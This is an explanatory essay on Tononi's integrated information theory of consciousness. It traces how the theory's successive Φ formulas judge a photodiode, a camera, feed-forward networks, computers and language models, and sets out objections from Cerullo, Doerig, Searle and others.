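# Tononi's photodiode and integrated information as a test of consciousness

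## The photodiode, the camera and the measure of integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed with collaborators since the early 2000s. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to integrated information, which is roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Tononi writes this quantity as Φ (phi). The main versions of the theory, from 2004, 2008, 2014 and 2023, use different formulas to calculate it.

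If the theory is right, it applies to anything with interacting parts, not only brains. Tononi's usual example of a very simple system is the photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light. In the 2004 version, the photodiode is an example of something that presumably has no experience, but by 2008 Tononi credits it with a tiny amount.

That verdict matters because Tononi wants to use Φ to judge whether subjects are conscious when nobody can ask them. His CV (IUSS Pavia, 2024) describes experiments in which information integration broke down during slow-wave sleep, under general anaesthesia and in vegetative patients, and suggests that such work could yield an objective marker of consciousness for patients who cannot communicate.

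### The person and the photodiode

In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi asks the reader to imagine facing a blank screen that switches on and off, and having to call out "light" when it comes on and "dark" when it goes off. Next to the reader is a photodiode that beeps when the screen lights up and otherwise stays silent. Both make the same distinction, but the reader sees light, while the photodiode, Tononi writes, "presumably" does not. What is the key difference between them?

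The same puzzle arises with neurons. Cells in the retina respond to light and pass the signal along, much as a photodiode would, but their activity does not seem to be what a person experiences, since someone who loses both retinas as an adult still has vivid visual dreams. Neurons higher up in the brain do track the experience closely, and Tononi wants to know what makes them special.

His answer uses the concept of information that the American engineer Claude Shannon introduced in the mid-twentieth century. Zimmer (2010), in a profile for *The New York Times*, traces Tononi's interest in it to medical school. Information in this sense is a reduction of uncertainty, so an outcome carries more information when it rules out more alternatives. The unit is the bit, the information gained when one of two equally likely alternatives is ruled out. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit, and a roll of a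 fair die, with its six equally likely faces, yields log₂(6), or about 2.59 bits. The general formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each outcome. A loaded die yields less information than a fair one because its result is easier to guess.

When the screen lights up, the photodiode enters one of two possible states, like the coin, while the person enters one of an enormous number. Tononi illustrates this by supposing that the screen shows, at random, frames from every film that anyone has made or ever could make. Each frame would put the viewer in a different state, so a person who sees plain light has ruled out darkness and all of those other images, whether or not the person thinks about them. The complexity of the scene does not matter either, since seeing a blank screen rules out as many alternatives as seeing a crowded street.

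A post in Conscious Entities' *Archive for July, 2008* (2008) raised the worry that the information in every conscious state would seem to be infinite, because when the lights go out, the person could instead have seen a picture of one grain of sand, or of two, and so on without end. The difficulty goes away if one counts the states a brain can enter rather than the pictures one could describe. Nobody can see the difference between ten thousand grains and ten thousand and one. The 2004 formula also limits Φ when a system has a finite number of elements, each with a finite number of activity levels.

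Tononi had used the comparison before 2004, in the title of his Italian book *Galileo e il fotodiodo* ("Galileo and the photodiode"), which Laterza published in 2003. The reasoning about alternatives appeared earlier, in *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), where Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman described the pure perception of a colour as the discrimination of one conscious state "from billions of other conscious states" (quoted in Fehlinger 2000, a mailing-list summary of the book).

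### A million photodiodes

Tononi uses the example of a digital camera to argue that having a large number of possible states is not enough for consciousness. He considers an idealised one-megapixel camera whose sensor chip is a collection of one million photodiodes. Each photodiode has two states, so the chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to 1,000,000 bits. The chip would also enter a different state for every frame of every possible film, yet Tononi writes that "nobody would believe that the camera is conscious."

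The camera's photodiodes do not interact. Each one responds only to its own spot of light. An observer can treat the chip as one thing with 2^1,000,000 states or as a million things with two states each, and nothing about the chip itself makes the first description better. If someone cut the chip into separate photodiodes, the camera would work exactly as before.

A brain could not be cut up in the same way and still work as before, because its elements depend on one another. Tononi finds a matching unity in experience. However hard people try, they cannot see a thing's colour independently of its shape, or the left half of the visual field independently of the right. Only surgery achieves something like that separation. When surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, they appear to create two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire than the original.

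According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, a photograph informs the person who looks at it, but the camera does not generate that information for itself, because its sensor's photodiodes make no difference to one another. Edelman and Tononi had made the same point in 2000 with a noisy television screen, whose many patterns look different to a viewer but make no difference to the set. In a later literary version of the argument, printed in Scientific American, a character named Galileo imagines a million photodiodes in a square array, each telling light from dark for its own dot of a picture, and concludes that "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole picture".

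So a conscious system needs a large repertoire of states, and that repertoire must belong to the system as a whole. Entropy measures only the size of the repertoire, so it is the same million bits for the camera as for a fully integrated system with equally many states. Φ is Tononi's attempt to measure both size and integration.

### How the 2004 version defines Φ

The calculation starts with a set of elements, which might be groups of neurons, and a partition, a division of the set into two parts, A and B. To find out how much A can affect B, one replaces A's elements with independent sources of random noise, so that A runs through all its possible outputs with equal probability, and then sees how varied B's responses are. The result is the effective information from A to B:

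EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Here H(AB) is the entropy of the two parts combined, and A is at its maximum entropy. The right-hand side is the standard formula for mutual information, which by itself measures only correlation. Because the noise cuts A off from any influence of B, any information the two still share must come from A's effects on B. The value is high if different outputs from A produce different responses in B, and zero if B does the same thing whatever A does. One then repeats the procedure from B to A and adds the two results.

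A system is only as integrated as its weakest link, so the next step is to find the partition across which the least effective information passes. Comparing the raw values would nearly always select a partition that cuts off one small element, because a single two-state element can exchange at most 1 bit in each direction. Tononi therefore divides each partition's effective information by the maximum entropy of its smaller side, picks the partition with the lowest ratio, and takes that partition's effective information before division as Φ.

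Noise in one half of the camera's chip doesn't affect the other half, so the camera's Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any system that can be split into groups that don't influence each other, however much activity there is within each group.

The last step is to decide which sets of elements count as subjects. One calculates Φ for every subset of two or more elements and discards any subset that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. In this version, the remaining subsets with Φ above zero are complexes, which Tononi calls the "subjects" of experience. Complexes can overlap and can exchange signals with elements outside them. On this account, the retina sends signals to the main complex in the brain without belonging to it.

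Tononi does not work out Φ for the photodiode in the 2004 paper, but the paper's rules are simple enough to apply. If the photodiode is a single element, it has no Φ, because the search begins with pairs. If it consists of two elements, a light sensor and a detector that copies the sensor, there is only one way to divide it. Noise in the sensor produces 1 bit of variation in the detector, and noise in the detector produces none in the sensor, so Φ is the sum, 1 bit. One-way influence is enough to produce Φ, as in one of the paper's own illustrations, where a chain of four elements, each connected to the next, forms a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits.

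The statement that the photodiode "presumably" sees nothing is therefore hard to reconcile with the formula, and also with the end of the 2004 paper, where Tononi concludes that consciousness is graded and that, to varying degrees, "it should exist in most natural (and artificial) systems." He adds that high levels are probably rare, because few systems are both specialised and integrated enough. He does not revise his statement about the photodiode.

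### One bit of consciousness

He did so in 2008, in "Consciousness as Integrated Information", a paper in *The Biological Bulletin*. The 2004 formula measures the range of effects that the parts of a system could have on one another. The 2008 formula instead measures how much the system's current state, together with the way the system works, reveals about its state a moment earlier.

The sensor and the detector can each be on or off, so the pair has four possible past states, all equally likely before one knows anything about the present. If the detector is now on, the sensor must have been on a moment ago, because the detector copies the sensor. That eliminates two of the four states. The detector's own past remains unknown, because its earlier state had no influence on anything.

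| Past state of the pair | Before looking | Detector now on | Same, with the connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor off, detector off | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sensor off, detector on | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sensor on, detector off | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sensor on, detector on | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Narrowing four equally likely past states to two yields log₂(4/2), or 1 bit, of information. To find out how much of that bit is integrated, one cuts the connection and measures how much information each part provides alone. Neither the sensor nor the detector now provides information about the other, so all four past states are equally likely again. The parts provide 0 bits separately, so Φ is the full 1 bit.

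Two such photodiodes next to each other form a miniature camera with sixteen possible past states. If both detectors are on, only four of those states remain possible, which gives 2 bits of information. Each photodiode would still generate 1 bit if the two were separated, so the pair generates no information beyond that of its parts. Φ for the pair is therefore zero, although each photodiode has a Φ of 1 bit.

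Tononi concluded from this that the photodiode has "exactly 1 bit of consciousness," a conclusion he had left open four years before. On his account, its state distinguishes one condition from one other, so its minimal experience could only be of things being one way and not another, without the colour, place or shape that a person sees.

The change also altered the thought experiment. In 2004 the reader had to explain why a person has experience and a photodiode does not. By 2008 both had it, and the reader had to explain why the person has so much more. According to the theory, the original intuition that the photodiode has no experience was slightly wrong.

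### From ruling out alternatives to being conscious

The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the claim that the quantity has anything to do with experience needs defending. The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo challenges this claim in *The Problem with Phi* (2015). He calls it the principle of information exclusion: a system's level of consciousness depends on how many perceptual possibilities it rules out. A person in a dark room rules out a lit room, but also blue elephants running about and everything else the person could have seen there. Cerullo grants that human brains discriminate among a great many states. This is unsurprising, since brains represent the world, and it does not follow that the discrimination produces the experience. He finds nothing in Tononi's papers to support the principle except Tononi's intuition, which he does not share.

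The design of the thought experiment gives Cerullo some support, because comparing a person with a photodiode cannot by itself show which of their differences matters for consciousness. They differ in many ways, including memory, attention, a body and a nervous system full of feedback, where signals return to the elements that sent them. The camera example narrows the possibilities a little by showing that a large repertoire of states is not sufficient for consciousness, but it relies on everyone agreeing that cameras are not conscious.

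Tononi's argument concerns meaning. In the 2008 paper, in a passage that Cerullo quotes, he writes that the excluded alternatives supply "added meaning" to the experience of light. A person distinguishes light from dark, but also from red, a face or a sound, and "light" means less as those contrasts are removed. In the 2004 paper, he makes a similar argument about the colour blue. He imagines removing the elements of a person's main complex one at a time, sparing only the active neurons that respond to blue. Without the neurons for red, blue would become a less specific colour. Once the neurons for shapes, sounds and thoughts were gone too, "seeing blue" would mean nothing, and the remaining circuit would tell blue from other colours "very much as a photodiode does".

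Tononi's 2004 paper offers some evidence for this. Damage to certain areas of the cortex removes colour from perception and also from memory, imagination and dreams, whereas people who lose their retinas still dream in colour. It seems reasonable to conclude that the quality of an experience depends on what else the brain could have registered. But this conclusion concerns what an experience is like when there is one. It does not show that a system that excludes many alternatives must have an experience, and the question about the photodiode is whether it has any experience at all.

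The neuroscientist Romain Brette challenges the meaning argument in a different way. In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, he imagines a photodiode that has always been in the dark. Its state still excludes light, and so still counts as informative, but Brette asks what that exclusion could mean to a device that has never been exposed to light. Tononi can reply that meaning lies in the causal relations inside the complex, and that a system's other states count even if it never enters them. He accepts that a brain whose neurons were all silent but ready to respond would be conscious, perhaps of nothing going on. This reply is consistent, but it makes "ruling out" a fact about how a mechanism would behave, and it is then harder to see why that should mean anything *to* the mechanism.

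The 2014 version of the theory did not fill the gap. Cerullo observes that it restates the principle as an axiom, one of a handful of statements about experience that Tononi takes to be self-evident. Cerullo accepts one half of the axiom, that every experience differs from others. He thinks Tononi added the other half, that an experience is what it is *by* differing from an immense number of alternatives. He also argues that even if the principle were granted, it would show at most that integrated information is necessary for consciousness. A test for consciousness in unfamiliar systems needs integrated information to be sufficient too.

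A theory can also earn acceptance through its predictions, even if one doubts its starting point. Tononi cites the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes very little to consciousness. Its patches work largely independently of one another. He simulated a network of three tightly connected modules of eight elements each, with little interaction between the modules, and found three separate complexes of 20 bits and no large one. His model of the split brain also breaks up into two complexes.

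To show how little this proves, Cerullo made up a rival, the Circular Coordinated Message Theory, which identifies consciousness with the amount of information that travels in loops. It has its own measure, Omicron, and its own supposedly self-evident principle. On this theory, the photodiode is unconscious because no information circulates in it. Like Tononi's theory, it predicts two subjects in a split brain and almost no consciousness in the cerebellum.

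Cerullo calls his theory trivial, but feedback is a serious candidate for what consciousness requires, which makes the comparison more damaging to Tononi's theory. The two theories agree about the brain but disagree about the photodiode. If a sensor feeds a detector and gets no feedback from it, the circuit scores zero on Cerullo's measure, Omicron, and 1 bit on Tononi's 2008 version of Φ. No observation of the cerebellum or of split-brain patients favours either number. Tononi's 2014 version also gives this circuit zero, because a photodiode now needs a connection from the detector back to the sensor to have any Φ.

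## Why feedback decides the verdict for photodiodes and computers

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which presents the version of the theory known as IIT 3.0, describes two photodiodes. It calls one unconscious because its detector drives an output and gets nothing back. In the other, a second element sends a signal back to the detector, and the paper calls this device "minimally conscious".

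### What changed between 2008 and 2014

The unconscious device has the same one-way wiring as the sensor and detector that had 1 bit in 2008, so the verdict changed because the rules did. In the earlier versions, a one-way connection was enough to give a device some Φ. From 2014, an element counts only if it has both a cause and an effect inside the system, and its score is the smaller of the two values. The detector affects the output, but nothing inside the device affects the detector and the output affects nothing inside the device, so both elements score zero.

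The partitions also changed, and each now cuts the connections between two parts in only one direction. Φ depends on the cut that changes the system least. In a one-way device, there are no backward connections to cut, so a backward cut changes nothing and Φ is zero.

The same reasoning rules out consciousness in every feed-forward system, however large. Its input layer has no cause within the system, so it is excluded. The next layer then becomes the input layer and is excluded in turn, until only a row of unconscious photodiodes is left.

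Oizumi and colleagues derive the two-way requirement from the unity of experience. If an element cannot affect the rest of a system, or the rest cannot affect it, then it is not part of the system from the system's own point of view. This is a reasonable definition of causal unity, but the observation that people see colour and shape together does not easily lead to a rule about the direction of signals. In 2008 Tononi drew a different rule from the same observation. Some independent evidence supports the newer rule, since several studies have linked loss of consciousness under anaesthesia to weaker feedback in the brain. But the brain also has many feedback circuits that seem to contribute nothing to consciousness, so in IIT feedback is necessary but not sufficient.

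### A photodiode with a memory

The conscious photodiode consists of a detector, D, and a predictor, P. D has two inputs from the light and one from P, and it turns on if at least two of the three are on. P copies D's previous state, so it serves as a one-step memory. After D turns on, P's signal makes it easier for D to turn on again.

Suppose exactly one of the two light inputs is on. D then needs one more active input, which only P can supply, so D comes on if P was on and goes off if P was off. Because P also copies D, each element has a cause and an effect in the other.

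This gives the device two concepts. In the 2014 version, a concept is what an element or group of elements specifies about the system's past and future beyond what its parts specify separately. D's concept is about P, and P's is about D. Φ is 1, but this is a different quantity from the 1 bit of 2008, because the 2014 formula measures how much a cut changes the whole set of concepts.

That is the published result for one light input. The other two rows of the table below are calculated from the published rule, assuming the light stays constant. IIT treats everything outside the system as a fixed background, so one can set the light and see whether P still makes a difference.

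| Light inputs on | D's next state | Does P affect D? | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off, whatever P does | No | 0 |
| One | Same as P's last state | Yes | 1 |
| Two | On, whatever P does | No | 0 |

In full light or in darkness, the feedback connection remains but has no influence, so the device is in effect a one-way photodiode. If the screen in Tononi's thought experiment lit up fully and turned on both inputs, this photodiode would therefore have no experience. It would have experience only in half-light, when the light alone does not determine what D does.

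Even then, the experience does not depend on whether D is on or off. Oizumi and colleagues note that with one light input, all four states of the pair give the same experience, which they describe roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". A temperature sensor with the same wiring would have it too. In the 2008 version of the theory, the photodiode's experience was at least tied to the distinction between light and dark. In the 2014 version, an outside observer can still see the device distinguish light from dark, but its experience no longer reflects the difference.

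### What "minimal" measures

Oizumi and colleagues call the photodiode's experience minimal in both quantity and quality. Another example in their paper makes the claim about quantity hard to accept. A larger feedback network has 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76 in the state they analyse. Their theory equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness, which makes this network less conscious than a photodiode with two concepts.

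Φ in this version measures how much a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point. A larger network can have a richer set of concepts than the photodiode and still lose little from such a cut. The photodiode can be called minimal in its number of concepts, but not in its Φ.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) separates the two ideas. Lower-case φs measures how hard a system is to divide and determines which sets of units are complexes. Capital Φ is now a sum over all the causes and effects that parts of the complex specify (its "distinctions") and all the overlaps among them (its "relations"). Φ is measured in ibits, which are bits weighted by a probability. A ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a Φ of 7.65 ibits, while six units in a more varied arrangement, with more than 1.5 million relations, have a Φ of 11,452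 ibits.

This puts the photodiode far below any richly connected network, but it does not determine how small systems rank against each other. Take two units that copy each other without error, as D and P do in half-light. Under the 2023 formulas, each unit specifies a cause and an effect, both in the other unit, which are together worth 1 ibit. For each unit, the cause and effect also overlap, which adds a relation worth 1 more. The pair's Φ, also calculated from the published formulas, is 4 ibits. One of the three-unit circuits in the 2023 paper can count to eight but has a lower Φ of 3.64.

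The 2023 version also allows a complex to consist of a single unit, which Albantakis and colleagues call a monad. The 2014 version ruled this out by definition, because a single element cannot be divided. One of the six-unit networks in the 2023 version breaks up into one pair and four monads. Since a complex must have causal power over itself, a monad has to influence its own next state. A one-way photodiode would still have no experience as a whole, but its detector might have one by itself if the detector's state influenced its own next state.

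The theory's rules may still be changing. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by Tononi and colleagues, adds a requirement that the smallest units always have a nonzero probability of entering an alternative state. If D and P were such units and copied each other perfectly, they would fail this requirement. Real components have some noise, so they might meet it.

### Same behaviour, different Φ

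Since the theory ties consciousness to feedback rather than behaviour, two devices can act alike while only one is conscious. Oizumi and colleagues built a feed-forward twin of their 17-concept network. The original stores the past by sending signals around loops, while the twin passes each element's state down a chain, with one link for each time step it must store. Later elements can then combine old and new signals without feedback. The twin needs many more elements, but it gives the same outputs as the original for at least four time steps, across 9⁴ (6,561) combinations of inputs. Because its Φ is zero, it is in their terms a zombie, a system that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience.

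Albantakis and colleagues use three circuits of three units each to rule out the explanation that the twin is merely an imitation with a different process inside. All three circuits count eight coins and then open a gate, going through the same cycle of eight internal states, one step per coin. They differ only in which pattern of on and off units stands for which number, and that difference requires different wiring. One circuit has a Φ of 21.01 ibits, another has 3.64, and the third is not a single complex but splits into three small ones. If functionalism is right that a mental state depends only on what it does, these circuits should not differ in experience.

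### Computers and language models

The same argument applies to computers. Functionalists generally expect that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reject this in *Consciousness* (2014), the preprint of Tononi and Koch (2015). They argue that simulating a brain does not give a computer the brain's consciousness, just as simulating a giant star does not make it bend space-time around itself. The physical computer is as real as the brain, so one has to examine its own circuits. Each circuit has few inputs and outputs, and Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break down into many tiny complexes of low Φ.

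Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this 2015 suspicion in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, using a system small enough to analyse. They had a basic stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory, reproduce everything a network of simple on-off units did. *Only what exists can cause* reports that the network has four logic gates and the computer has 117. The four gates form a single complex. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero, and only fragments of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, have any integrated information. Those fragments would have the same trivial structure whatever the computer was simulating.

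Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer's program makes no difference to its Φ, so a cleverer program would not make the machine conscious. They therefore conclude that a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without having human experience.

Oizumi and colleagues put the practical limit for a full calculation at about a dozen elements. A result for 117 gates was still possible because showing that a system's φ is zero only requires finding one cut that makes no difference to the system. Establishing a positive value requires searching through every cut. The researchers who analyzed the 117-gate computer argue that their result does not depend on its size, but a modern processor has a different design, and nobody has calculated its Φ.

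A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, signals pass once through a stack of layers, and the program then adds the token to the input and starts again. In IIT, consciousness depends on how the physical components of the chips affect one another, so neither the feed-forward pass nor the loop through the model's own text decides whether it is conscious. Both are features of the program, and a program full of feedback would get the same verdict on the same chips. Albantakis and colleagues apply this even to superintelligent programs, which they expect to experience nothing, or nearly nothing, on feed-forward hardware or on hardware with critical bottlenecks.

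The theory's proponents have kept to this approach as AI has become more capable. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) starts from the essential properties of experience rather than from behaviour, and examines what kind of physical system could have them. Under this approach, a model's fluent description of its feelings does not count as evidence that it has any.

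The theory does not require living tissue, however. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* distinguishes IIT from both computational functionalism and the view that only organisms can be conscious. A neuromorphic chip has physical circuits that connect and interact somewhat as neurons do, and Tononi and Koch accept that one with the brain's connectivity and dynamics would be conscious. *Only what exists can cause* more cautiously sets aside fully neuromorphic and quantum computers. The verdict on a language model might therefore differ between today's processors and a brain-like chip, even if its output were the same.

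### The functionalist reply

The comparison with a star is circular because it assumes that consciousness, like gravity, can't be reproduced by simulation. A simulated star has no gravity because gravity depends on mass, but a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain is conscious depends on whether consciousness requires a particular physical property, as gravity does, or only the right computation, as addition does.

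*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) develops a reply of this kind. On this view, a machine simulating a brain only has to have the same organisation in its own physical dynamics, in the respects that matter for consciousness. It does not have to duplicate the brain's biology, and a simulation doesn't do so, just as simulated water does not make the computer wet. The paper grants that describing a machine as running the right computation is not enough. This brings it fairly close to IIT, since both require organisation that is really present in the machine. They disagree about how detailed the match has to be, since for IIT even the wiring of three coin-counting units matters.

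*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges IIT's rejection of functionalism with versions of a thought experiment in which electronic substitutes gradually replace a person's neurons. If every substitute does what the neuron did, the person goes on talking and reporting vivid colours. But if the new hardware has the wrong causal structure, IIT implies that the person's experience shrinks or vanishes during the replacement without the person ever noticing or mentioning it. Tononi and Koch can accept this, because they deny that reports are reliable in such a case. It is still a serious difficulty for their view, since reports are the main evidence for consciousness in everyone else.

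Researchers who assess AI systems have mostly worked from functionalist assumptions. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a list of indicators from several scientific theories and adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. They left IIT out because it conflicts with that hypothesis. One of their indicators concerns feedback in the algorithm, which a program can have on any hardware. The simulated network in Findlay's computer could satisfy it while the computer's φ stayed at zero. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, likewise treat IIT as an alternative view rather than a source of indicators. We therefore can't infer from a system's score on these lists whether it is conscious according to IIT.

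### The unfolding argument

In 2019 the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the feed-forward twin to argue against integrated information theory. Their "unfolding argument" is named after the procedure of unfolding a network's loops into a longer one-way network. Experiments on consciousness depend on what subjects say or do. Any feedback network has a feed-forward twin with the same inputs and outputs, so the two would say and do the same things in every experiment. Researchers could look inside and see that the wiring differs, but they could not treat this as evidence of a difference in consciousness, because the link between wiring and consciousness is what they are trying to establish.

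Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. They argue that it is false if the unfolded network is conscious, and outside science if the network is not, because no experiment could show that it lacks consciousness. The argument also applies to any other theory that requires feedback as such for consciousness.

IIT's proponents answer that the theory does not have to be tested on zombies. Oizumi and colleagues accept behaviour and reports as reliable guides in healthy, awake adults, and propose to validate the theory there before applying it to patients, animals and machines. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* also bases confidence about machines on tests in humans. Some of those tests have gone well, with measures of brain complexity inspired by IIT able to distinguish conscious from unconscious subjects. Albantakis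 and colleagues also make riskier predictions. For example, neurons that are silent but able to fire should contribute to experience, whereas disabled neurons should not, even if both look equally quiet on a recording.

This answer addresses the charge that IIT makes no testable predictions at all. Physicists, too, apply well-tested theories where they cannot check the result. Unfolded networks may also matter little in biology. They need far more units and wiring than networks with loops, so evolution is unlikely to have produced many of them. Feedback could therefore be a useful sign of consciousness in animals, even if it is not what consciousness consists of.

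But success in humans supports extending IIT to machines only if the results favour it over theories that agree with it about humans and disagree about machines. In a human brain, wiring and function usually change together. Anaesthesia disrupts feedback between areas of the cortex, but it also stops the patient from remembering, deciding and answering questions, so a functionalist can explain the loss of consciousness equally well. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the wiring without changing any function, including the ability to report. The subject would give the same report as before, whichever theory was true.

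## The objection that a photodiode cannot be conscious

Many people don't need an experiment to reject IIT's verdict on the photodiode. They find it absurd and conclude that any theory leading to it must be wrong. The argument has two premises:

1. If IIT is true, some photodiodes are conscious.
2. No photodiode is conscious.
3. Therefore, IIT is false.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a defender of IIT has to reject one of them. Tononi accepts that his theory makes some photodiodes conscious and denies that this is absurd, although he plays the result down in his recent writing.

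### What IIT attributes to a photodiode

According to The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, IIT attributes experience to anything with a non-zero maximum of integrated information. Since 2014, a photodiode has met this condition only if its detector receives feedback. Even then, the device does not see light, since a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience. IIT also does not attribute thoughts, moods or a self to the device. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, treat all of these as features that an experience can lack.

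Some versions of the objection therefore deny something that Tononi does not claim. The blog post *consciousness information theory and brain bugs* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who compared the photodiode with a thermometer: "The mercury in the glass knows nothing about temperature". Tononi can agree, since he does not think that the photodiode knows anything about light. He claims that being the device feels like something, however little.

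It is hard to say what that something is. Tononi and Boly write that every experience, "even that of pure darkness and silence, is unfathomably rich". Taken literally, this would mean that the photodiode has no experience, since it has only a handful of distinctions and relations. They presumably mean human experience, because they appeal to what people find when they introspect. If so, introspection gives no example of the kind of experience they attribute to the photodiode.

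### Is there more to the objection than intuition?

The main reason to accept the premise that no photodiode is conscious is that it seems obvious. A photodiode does nothing that suggests experience and looks nothing like a brain, but this only means that the usual evidence for consciousness is missing. Electronics can fully explain what the device does without reference to experience, but the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people are not conscious. Tononi and Boly point out that a detailed enough model of a person's neurons would predict the person's behaviour with "neither need nor room for experience".

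Tononi and Boly reply to a similar objection, about large grids of simple elements, that intuition is a poor guide here, as it is to whether the earth moves. The philosopher Adam Pautz doubts that IIT is even a clear theory, but he agrees that strange predictions do not refute it. He observes in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019) that some of the best theories in physics make them too. If a theory fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept what it implies about other things. But functionalist theories fit much of the same human data without implying that photodiodes are conscious.

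IIT's defenders also can't dismiss intuition altogether. Tononi's argument for integration relied on the common judgement that a camera is not conscious. If that judgement counts in favour of the theory, the equally common judgement that a photodiode is not conscious should count against it. He could give up the camera example and argue from the unity of experience alone, but he would lose his clearest illustration of why a large number of states is not enough for consciousness.

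### Searle's exchange with Koch and Tononi

In a January 2013 review of Christof Koch's book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, Searle argued that consciousness cannot consist of information, because information depends on an observer and consciousness does not. This argument does not rest on finding the idea of a conscious photodiode absurd. A person's pain, like a mountain, exists whether or not anyone else recognises it. Searle compared information to money, which exists only because people treat certain things as money. A photodiode's state carries information about light only for someone who knows what the device does.

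Koch and Tononi replied that March in a letter to The New York Review of Books, published under the title "Can a Photodiode Be Conscious?", though they do not mention photodiodes in it. They agree with Searle that consciousness does not depend on an observer, and that information in Shannon's sense does, because a signal means something only to whoever interprets it. They argue that integrated information is a different notion, consisting of "differences that make a difference" to the system itself.

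Searle was not persuaded. He quoted Tononi's 2008 sentence about the photodiode's 1 bit of consciousness, called it "a stunning claim", and repeated that the device by itself knows nothing. He argued that if Koch and Tononi really distinguish the two kinds of information, they should count the photodiode's as the kind that depends on an observer. He said the same about smartphones and about protons, which Koch had described as tiny integrated systems of three quarks.

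Koch and Tononi have the better case on this point. The detector in a feedback photodiode affects the memory element whether or not anyone interprets its state as a sign of light. Cutting the connection changes how the device works, and one could calculate its Φ without knowing that it responds to light. IIT also has a rule for what counts as an element, for instance a neuron or a molecule, which is to use the level of detail at which integrated information is highest, so an observer doesn't have to choose.

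Searle's final objection is harder to answer. Even if Koch and Tononi's measure does not depend on an observer, they still need to explain why a system with a positive score should feel like anything. Without an explanation, he wrote, the theory is "unmotivated". The three were due to continue the debate that July at a conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, but according to ASSC's *Journal Club* (2013), Searle cancelled and the psychologist Gary Marcus took his place.

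### From human experience to the photodiode

Tononi and Boly start from experience. They think questions like Searle's are mistaken to take the physical world as given and ask how experience arises from it. They argue that every conceivable experience exists for itself and is specific, unified, definite and structured. They translate each property into a requirement on a system's causes and effects, and identify an experience with the structure that meets all the requirements, with "no additional ingredients".

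This reasoning faces Cerullo's objection that what is necessary for consciousness may not be sufficient for it. Tononi and Boly therefore need their list of properties to be complete, and they defend it by arguing that other candidates are not essential. They argue that an experience does not need a location in space, because one can conceive of a pure smell that has none. Nor does it need an object, because boredom need not be about anything, or a self, because people lose their sense of self when an action film absorbs them.

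The photodiode, however, lacks all of these features at once, and consciousness may survive the loss of any one of them without surviving the loss of all. The closest human case that Tononi and Boly describe is a state that experienced meditators call pure presence, which has no thoughts, self or objects. Yet meditators typically describe it as a vivid experience of vast, often luminous space, which is far more than things being one way and not another.

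This gives the objector a reason beyond intuition. Nobody has an example of an experience with so little in it, and it is unclear whether anyone can conceive of one. Such experiences may still exist, but IIT cannot derive their existence from self-evident truths about experience if it is doubtful that its list of those truths is complete.

### Is IIT a form of panpsychism?

Searle also charged IIT with panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in some form throughout nature. "Consciousness cannot spread over the universe like a thin veneer of jam", he wrote, because one person's consciousness has to end somewhere and another's begin. Koch and Tononi replied that IIT already provides those boundaries, because when sets of elements overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. By this rule, they argued, each citizen of the United States is conscious but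 the country as a whole is not.

According to IIT, a camera chip and a heap of sand are not conscious as wholes, because their parts are too independent of one another. Tononi and Boly apply the same reasoning to planets, trees and the human body. A body is well integrated, but a region of its cortex is more integrated, so the experience belongs to that region alone. IIT therefore doesn't have to explain, as panpsychists do, how the tiny experiences of particles add up to a person's. While the person is conscious, the neurons in that region have no experiences of their own.

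All this distinguishes IIT from the view that every object has a mind, but it doesn't help with the photodiode, which is not a mere collection of independent parts. It also allows for a vast number of very small subjects. Tononi and Boly suggest that, outside the conscious part of the cortex, a person's body probably consists of "trillions of mini complexes supported by its cells". Koch went further in his book, calling IIT "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and describing the entire cosmos as "suffused with sentience". Searle quoted both phrases in his reply. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *romantic reductionist* (2013), Koch named the problem of aggregates as a major flaw of panpsychism, while still arguing that consciousness is much more widespread than people assume. These two positions are compatible, because small subjects could exist almost everywhere even if hardly any familiar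 object is one.

Tononi and Boly are more guarded, writing that most things, from subatomic particles to galaxies, would "not be conscious at all, or not meaningfully so". The objector can accept only the first of these possibilities, because the second allows a very small amount of experience and the premise was that a photodiode has none.

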